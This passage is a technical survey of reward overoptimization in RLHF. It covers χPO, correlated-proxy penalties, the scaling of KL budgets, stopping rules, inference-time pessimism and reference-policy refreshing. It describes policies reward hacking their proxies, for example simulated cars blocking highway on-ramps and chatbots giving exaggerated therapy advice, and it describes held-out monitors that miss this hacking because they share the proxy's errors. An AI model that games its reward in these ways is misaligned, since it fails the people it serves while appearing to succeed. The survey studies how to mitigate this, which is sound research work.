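### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into a training method called χ²-preference optimization (χPO). It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves

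−log σ(β · log[π/π_ref](chosen) − β · log[π/π_ref](rejected))

The same derivation works for many other penalties. Given a convex function f, the f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) under the reference policy. KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z log z, and chi-squared divergence to f(z) = ½(z − 1)². When a small amount of probability moves to a response, the objective changes at the rate r − β · f′(π/π_ref). At the optimum this rate has to be equal for all responses with positive probability, since otherwise moving probability between two of them would help. So

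r(x, y) = β · f′(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

For the chi-squared divergence, f′(z) is z − 1. This causes a problem, because the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation doesn't hold for them. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together:

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, so f′(z) = z + log z

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, which keeps every probability positive. Any positive weight on the KL part gives the same theoretical guarantee, so its only job is to make the equation valid. The function φ(z) = z + log z is called the link function. χPO's loss is DPO's loss with φ in place of the logarithm:

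−log σ(β · φ([π/π_ref](chosen)) − β · φ([π/π_ref](rejected)))

The full method also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true reward.

The new link function greatly reduces how far the policy can favor one response. Some response must have a ratio of at most 1, so its φ is at most 1. At the optimum, any two values of φ differ by at most R/β, so the largest ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, which means z is at most 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). The new link function therefore lowers the limit from 148 to 6 when R/β = 5, and from about 22,000 to 11 when R/β = 10.

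### A case where the data can't settle the reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and m comparisons. The reference policy gives response 0 with probability 1/2, responses 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2m) each, and response 3 otherwise. Response 0 has a reward of 0.5. Either response 1 or response 2 has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as does response 3. With 100 comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither response 1 nor response 2, and in those datasets maximum likelihood can't be used to determine which of the two has the reward of 1.

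Suppose response 1 is the good one but the estimated reward favors response 2. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives response 2 about 60% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. Under the mixed penalty with the same β, the policy gives response 2 3% of the time and response 0 about 93% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.47, close to the 0.50 it would get by always giving response 0.

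A larger β helps the KL-penalized policy, which averages 0.42 at β = 0.2. But as the dataset grows, its shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's, even when each method uses its best β. DPO with an added supervised loss also fails on problems of this kind.

### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues proved that, for any policy π one might want to match and a suitable β, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of π's by no more than roughly

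V · e^(2R) · √(C(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / m)

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V bounds the reward differences that the candidate policies can imply. The guarantee depends on coverage only through π, as single-policy concentrability requires.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that true rewards lie between 0 and R. It also assumes realizability, meaning the network can exactly represent the best policy under the true reward and the mixed penalty. Realizability is a standard assumption in this kind of theory, but it is hard to check for a real language model.

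The result has other practical limits. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is not very informative for datasets of ordinary size. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model. A response whose reward is five points higher wins 99.3% of comparisons, so it is hard to estimate the exact size of the gap from the labels. The best β also depends on C(π) and on true rewards, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√m avoids this problem, but then the bound grows with C(π) instead of its square root.

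The single-policy guarantee also requires the Bradley–Terry assumption. People's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for preferences in general, even when it only has to decide between two possible preference models.

### χPO on Reddit summaries

The χPO experiments used the Reddit summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The policy was Pythia-1B, a small open model, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. Each win rate is an average over three training runs.

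| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, a β of 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO are statistically indistinguishable. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is more robust to poor settings, but provides no evidence that its best performance is higher. χPO can also be overtrained, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell to 48.0% after four passes.

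Comparing the methods at equal β also favors χPO somewhat, because its mixed penalty is stronger for the same β. χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. A comparison at equal KL divergence would better show how much the shape of the penalty contributes.

### Correlated proxies and visited states

A separate line of work arrives at the chi-squared divergence without assuming anything about preference data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the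 reference policy.

This definition excludes some overoptimized policies, because a policy can be well past the peak in true reward and still be better than the reference policy. It also excludes obviously bad proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1.

In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy includes average speed. In normal driving, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. But the cars optimized for the proxy learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

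Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · (C − 1)))

where C is the coverage coefficient for situations and actions together. If ρ = 0.8 and C = 5, a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75. A proxy gain below 1.2 guarantees nothing. Since C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½, the formula suggests training on the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of that divergence.

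The effect of a penalty also depends on what the divergence compares. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions of the learned and reference policies in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, a distribution known as the occupancy measure. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy differs little from it in each action, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

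The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to a given prompt, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the response ends the episode. They can differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because early actions determine what the agent faces later.

The occupancy measure can't be calculated directly, so occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behavior and estimates the probability ratio from its output. The experiments covered five environments, including a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

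| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
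| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Switching the penalty from actions to visited states had the clearest effect in glucose control, where penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the tomato grid. When the penalty compared visited states alone, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulation (−10.24 against −10.68).

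For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, but KL's results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. This is weak evidence that changing the divergence helps ordinary RLHF. The experiment also used the true reward to select the penalty weights, which a developer could not do.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimizes one fixed proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and look for the policy with the best result under the worst of them. The worst reward has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the problem into maximizing

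ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C − 1 − (proxy gain)²)

This is also a lower limit on the true gain, in the same units as before. In the example above, it is 0.92, compared with 0.75 for ORPO's limit. It is higher because raising the proxy reward at all requires some movement away from the reference policy, and the new formula doesn't penalize that part of the movement.

In tests on the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising because the method optimizes worst-case reward. The more useful finding is that ORPO's second network had received too little training to estimate the probability ratios well, so ORPO's policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training that network longer made ORPO more robust, so a penalty with good theoretical properties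 can fail when it is poorly estimated.

The method still needs a value for ρ, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. They also warn that preparing for every correlated reward may be too cautious, since many of those rewards are implausible. One variant limits the rewards to weighted sums of known features. It did better when those features were the right ones, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

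### Penalizing only unsupported tokens

All these methods penalize moving away from the reference policy, even toward responses that the reward model can judge well. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to penalize only leaving the reward model's training data. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in those data. A token is unsupported if it has zero probability in the data, given the text so far.

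During reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the reward that will follow each token. Dai and colleagues replace this estimate with the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens and calculate it as usual for the others. They prove that this yields the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The theorem assumes the reward model's scores are correct, so it doesn't guarantee protection against errors on supported responses.

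One test of whether support predicts accuracy compared responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When the new response was fully supported, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs, which is close to the reward model's accuracy on its test set. When the new response wasn't fully supported, agreement was 58.10%, not far above guessing.

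For the main experiment, they used a gold model based on Llama3-8B to relabel 30,000 preference pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these pairs, with Alpaca-7B as the policy. At all three sizes, their method reached a higher gold reward than plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on proxy reward and two kinds of reward model ensemble. Its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward of runs with a KL penalty had already declined. In the older methods, overoptimization coincided with a sharp increase in unsupported tokens.

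These results come from a synthetic gold model and one 7-billion-parameter policy. Language models also never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so any implementation needs a cutoff, and that choice affects how cautious the method is. Dai and colleagues also note that for unfamiliar prompts, there may be no response that the reward model can score reliably.

### The cost for a good but rare response

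Caution lowers the reward when the best response is one that the reference policy seldom gives. If the estimated reward in the four-response example had favored response 1, the good one, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.1 would average 0.80, and the policy under the mixed penalty only 0.50. If the estimate is equally likely to be right or wrong, the KL-penalized policy averages 0.50 and the mixed-penalty policy 0.48. In this example, the stronger penalty greatly improves the bad case but slightly lowers the average.

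The drawback of the mixed penalty is clearer when the reward is accurate. Suppose the reference policy solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct solution scores one point more than a wrong one. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty solves it 96% of the time, while the best policy under the mixed penalty solves it only 0.9% of the time. Reaching 50% under the mixed penalty would require a β about 50 times smaller, which would also weaken the protection against reward errors on every other prompt.

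Limits on the probability ratio are tighter than they may seem for long responses, because they apply to the whole response. With a limit of 6, the policy can make each token of a 500-token response only about 0.4% more likely on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.8 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64 sampling.

Rarity is only a rough guide to uncertainty, because a reward model may score a rare response accurately if its features resemble those of common ones. Zhu and colleagues' method measures coverage by features, so it deducts little for an unusual response in a direction the data cover well. Dai and colleagues' method doesn't penalize a rare response if its tokens are supported. But if the data contain nothing like the response, no penalty can determine whether it is good. For that case, Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons between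 responses whose feature differences the existing data cover worst.

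## How much optimization to allow

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger KL penalty acted much like stopping early, so the developer still had to know when to stop. Developers can control the amount of optimization before, during or after training. Before training, they can set a KL budget, which limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. During training, they can use a stopping rule, which ends the run when a monitored signal gets worse. After training, they can use checkpoint selection, comparing saved versions of the policy and keeping the best.

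Setting a budget requires forecasting where gold reward will peak. A stopping rule needs no forecast, but it has to distinguish a real decline from a noisy dip using only the curve so far. Checkpoint selection uses the whole curve, but it requires training past the peak. The highest of many noisy scores is usually due partly to luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh evaluation.

### Why a budget doesn't carry over between algorithms

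*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the KL divergence of its PPO policies is typically "below 100 nats". Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats, and best-of-n would need around 10²² samples to reach 50 nats. PPO's larger divergence doesn't mean that it optimized the reward many times harder than best-of-n.

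KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Sorting responses into narrow bands of proxy reward splits the divergence into two parts, one from shifts between bands and one from changes in the mix of responses within each band. Best-of-n changes almost nothing within a band, because it treats responses with the same score alike, but reinforcement learning can change both parts. If a policy starts opening every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses once in 1,000 answers, this alone adds 6.9 nats, as much divergence as best-of-2,700 produces, even if the phrase doesn't affect the reward.

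KL divergence is more useful for comparing runs of one algorithm. Bai and colleagues found that proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy shifts the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

### How the budget should grow with the data

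A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much more in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p, a rough stand-in for how well preference data carry over between prompts. The policy sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may diverge from the reference policy by at most K nats on average. Its expected gain in gold reward then satisfies

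gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Apart from constants, the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K). The proof bounds the gain twice, once for each term in the minimum.

The first half uses only the divergence. The reference policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so the gold reward of its choice, measured from the mean, follows a normal distribution. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Taking f to be t times the gold reward above the mean gives

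t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

for every positive t. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second half uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M distinct responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those others adds nothing on average. The policy therefore can't beat someone who knows the exact gold reward of every compared response and picks the best candidate. On average there are at most 2pM such candidates, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing none of them.

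Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve this rate. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K candidates and picks the highest-ranked one. With noisy labels, the construction ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the gain has the same form with a smaller constant.

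The budget K should therefore grow like log M. A smaller budget gives up some of the attainable gain, and a larger one can't increase it. Beyond this point, gold reward levels off rather than falling in the theorem's construction, where the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. A decline requires a proxy with miscalibrated uncertainty, as trained reward models have.

### Testing the law

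To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts for any n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that four formulas explain for the reweighted responses. Each formula has the form a + b·f(M), with a and b fitted.

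| Proxy size | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results for best-of-n are nearly the same. They clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the case for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two fit about equally well, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favored √log M only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Over this range log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is close to a linear function of log M.

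The choice between √log M and log M matters when deciding how much data to buy. If gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by about 40% (a factor of √(12.6/6.4)), and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, adds only 22%. If gain is proportional to log M, the first increase nearly doubles it. These percentages leave out the fitted constant a, which would change them, so they don't predict the gain for a particular reward model.

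For best-of-n, where K is roughly log n − 1, a budget that grows like log M means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiment doesn't test this advice directly, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. The formula also can't give a budget in nats, because p is unknown. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts. They trained no policy and used no human labels. The law is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly, but a developer still needs a way to find the peak in a particular run.

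### Finding a stopping point without gold labels

One option is to score the policy with a second reward model that it never trains against. Bai and colleagues did this in the Anthropic split-data test described earlier, using preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. With larger preference models, this gap appeared at higher scores.

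The policy may still be improving while the gap grows, so the sign to stop is a fall in the held-out score. Holding out half the data weakens the proxy, but under the pure √log M law, halving 300,000 comparisons would lower the attainable gain by only about 3%.

Periodic human evaluation is more direct. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training. The policies improved considerably, but not by the amounts the preference model predicted. Small declines are hard to detect this way, because distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,400 comparisons at 95% confidence.

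A single average can also hide opposite trends. Earlier in the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper edge of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness, so no stopping point would have suited both. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

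A simple warning statistic, which needs no new labels, compares the policy's scores with the range of scores in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests a more elaborate statistic that detects outliers among the policy's responses. Using this statistic to decide when to stop training gave higher win rates than using a KL penalty with the same standard reward model, with Llama2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge.

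Any monitoring signal is noisy, so deciding when to stop training requires a rule. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after k consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule in a simulator where 60% of RLHF runs peaked 55–75% of the way through and the rest kept improving. With k = 2, the rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when training loss plateaued caught 38% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

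The savings depended heavily on how often the model was evaluated. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%. At the default interval of 15%, a rule with k = 4 almost never stopped a run, since a curve that peaks after the halfway point leaves time for only about three more evaluations. These figures come from curves that the researchers drew themselves, assuming that the evaluation score falls when quality falls. That assumption is the hardest part to ensure in practice.

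### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A held-out reward model can miss overoptimization when it shares the proxy's errors. Suppose a policy's true quality falls from 1.0 to 0.8 between two checkpoints, while an error common to both reward models grows from 0.2 to 0.6 and an error found only in the proxy grows from 0.3 to 1.0. The proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and the held-out score rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The growing gap between the two scores correctly indicates overoptimization, but a rule that stops training when the held-out score falls would let training continue.

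Bai and colleagues warned that this could happen in their split-data test, where the two models may share errors from their common base model and from the labelers. A monitor with a different base model and data collected differently should share fewer errors, though it may be less accurate on ordinary responses.

Human evaluation avoids the reward model's mistakes but can repeat those of the original labelers. If the labelers preferred confident answers without checking them, evaluators who work the same way will also prefer the overoptimized policy. Evaluators who have time to check facts are more likely to notice the decline. Warning statistics can fail for a different reason. An outlier test based on the reward model's representations will miss a bad response if the model represents it as an ordinary one.

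A monitor can also lose its independence when developers use it to make choices. A developer who tries 50 training setups and keeps the one with the best held-out score is optimizing that score, if only weakly. Wang and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds and often end up with the same blind spots. The final evaluation should therefore use judgments that played no part in earlier choices.

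### Pessimism at inference time

With best-of-n, a developer can change the amount of optimization for each request without retraining. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a group that includes some of the researchers behind χPO, analyzed what this flexibility can achieve. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, R the range of rewards, and C the coverage coefficient of a good policy one wants to match. Up to constants, and once n is large enough compared with C, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

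R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε

The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n's own coverage coefficient is about n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section, the average error on selected responses can therefore reach about √(n/2) · ε.

Choosing n to balance the two terms leaves a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shortfall scales as ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and other factors. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can't do better in general, because n controls both how many good responses are sampled and how heavily the selection relies on the scores.

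Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these roles. It draws n responses and gives each the weight

w = max(0, (proxy reward − λ)/β)

where it sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength β. For example, if four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The target policy gives the top response 75% of the time and the second-best 25%, whereas best-of-4 always returns the top one.

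No matter how large n is, no response can be more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For a fixed β, the method's theoretical guarantee therefore holds for every sufficiently large n. With the right β, the guarantee matches the best possible rate, but the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

In tests on mathematics and science questions, the method helped most when the reward model was poor. With Phi-3-Mini as the policy and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the unassisted policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers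 used its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers understate the pessimistic method's advantage, because in their theory best-of-n does nearly as well on such tasks.

### Tuning n against hacking

A simpler approach keeps best-of-n and looks for the n at which true reward peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold, and their HedgeTune algorithm finds it by setting a derivative to zero. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and q(u) the average true reward at that rank. The condition for best-of-n is

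∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The middle factor is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n), roughly the top 1/n of responses. Increasing n makes those responses more likely and all others less likely, and at the threshold the two effects on true reward cancel.

As an invented example, suppose a response at rank u has quality q(u) = u − 0.8u⁵⁰. Quality rises with rank up to about the 93rd percentile, then drops from 0.91 to 0.2 at the very top. The average quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 50). This is 0.48 for a single sample, peaks at 0.78 for n = 8 and falls to 0.46 for n = 100.

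This curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, it is either monotone or has a single turning point. If one adds 0.8u⁵⁰⁰⁰ to the example, so that the very highest-scoring responses are good again, average quality still peaks near n = 8, falls to 0.34 around n = 500 and then rises again. The curve does have a single peak if quality rises with rank and then falls. Since HedgeTune looks for one zero of the derivative, it is safer to plot the whole curve as well, which takes little compute with a single pool of scored responses.

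HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among n responses at random with probabilities that increase exponentially with proxy reward. One test used a proxy designed to be wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Another test used 44-million-parameter proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model, and tuning recovered the peak in true reward wherever there was one. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore it and sample from the reference policy.

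The method needs true-reward scores for a calibration set, which could come from a stronger reward model or an AI judge too expensive to run on every request. It therefore needs fewer gold labels, but still needs some, and if the judge shares the proxy's errors, the chosen n will be too high. The calibrated n is also an average over prompts, and the proxy may already be unreliable at n = 10 on some prompts but still reliable at n = 1,000 on others.

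## Moving or averaging the reference policy

A fixed reference policy limits what a policy can learn. Suppose the reference policy gives the highest-scoring answer to a question once in a million attempts, and every other answer scores one point less. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the highest-scoring answer only 2% of the time, however long training continues. If the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again with the same β, the share rises to 99.8%. But if the answer scores higher only because of an error in the reward model, the policy now gives a bad answer 99.8% of the time.

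The word "reset" covers several operations in this literature. Refreshing the reference replaces the model against which the penalty compares the policy, without changing the policy itself. Resetting the policy replaces its weights with older or averaged ones. Weight averaging merges several sets of weights into one model, which can serve as the policy or as the reference. Restarting from dataset states changes where in a response the policy starts writing, without changing any weights.

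### How small steps add up

If each round of training reaches its optimum before the developer refreshes the reference, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies again each time. After k rounds the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model. This is the policy that a single run with a penalty of β/k would produce.

Suppose proxy rewards are normally distributed under the original model with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. One round raises the average proxy reward by 1 and moves the policy by 0.5 nats, less than best-of-4 does. Exponential reweighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its width, so each later round does the same from its new starting point. After k rounds, the divergence from the original model is k²/2 nats. The last column below applies the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues, with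 the invented coefficients 1 and 0.4 from the first section.

| Rounds | KL from latest reference | KL from original model | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 18 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.54 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 162 | −0.22 |

Over the first ten rounds, the individual steps sum to only 5 nats, but the total divergence is 50 nats because KL divergences don't add like distances along a line. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference would see 0.5 nats in every round.

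Coverage deteriorates even faster. In this example the coverage coefficient after k rounds is exp(k²), so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average reward error grows from 1.6 times the reward model's original error after one round to 90 times after three. Real runs usually refresh the reference before reaching the optimum, which slows the drift but doesn't bound it.

### Refreshing the reference in DPO

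Trust region DPO (TR-DPO) refreshes the reference while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, describe two versions. In both, the policy and the reference start out identical, and the policy takes ordinary DPO steps. The soft version blends the weights after every step:

reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference

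The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference policy every τ steps. The researchers applied the same updates to IPO and KTO, two methods related to DPO that use different losses.

The researchers argue for refreshing the reference policy because DPO can get stuck. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which moves probability to responses outside the data. The loss weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. This weight is 0.5 when m = 0 and 0.007 when m = 5. Once m is large for most pairs, the loss is nearly flat, and they hypothesize that training can then no longer move probability back to the responses in the data. A hard refresh resets every m to zero, which returns each weight to 0.5. However, this also removes DPO's natural limit on further training, on pairs that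 the policy already ranks correctly.

With α = 0.6, one of the main settings, the reference stays very close to the policy, lagging by only two-thirds of a training step if the weights move at a constant rate. The penalty therefore restrains the policy very little, and the total drift depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

In a small artificial problem, run with 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability toward sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it away from them. The larger experiments used Pythia models, and GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's responses with DPO's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table lists TR-DPO's win and loss percentages, without ties.

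| Policy size | Update | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | soft | 42.4 to 32.4 | 46.4 to 41.8 |
| 2.8 billion | hard | 39.8 to 36.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9 billion | soft | 35.0 to 40.6 | 40.0 to 47.8 |
| 6.9 billion | hard | 39.6 to 37.4 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12 billion | soft | 40.0 to 36.0 | 43.8 to 45.0 |
| 12 billion | hard | 39.4 to 34.2 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

TR-DPO lost four of the twelve comparisons. The standard error of each margin is about four points, so most of these margins could be due to chance.

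The gains were larger with Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% for DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, it rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper that used the same setup. The best refresh interval also varied widely, from τ = 32 here to τ = 512 for Pythia.

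Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods at equal drift by training 2.8-billion-parameter policies with various values of β and measuring each policy's KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low divergence the methods scored about the same. At higher divergence DPO's quality fell first, while TR-DPO's quality peaked higher and at a larger divergence. They conclude that lowering β can't replace refreshing the reference policy. Since refreshing after full convergence is equivalent to lowering β, any real advantage must come from the path that training takes. The evidence for that advantage comes from one small model and one AI judge.

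The method has since become a standard technique. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the remedy for a "stale" reference and describes a hybrid that blends the weights only at intervals.

### Pulling the policy back

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, periodically returns the policy toward its starting point. During training, it keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which recent weights count most. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the policy with this average, resets the average to the initial model, and resumes training.

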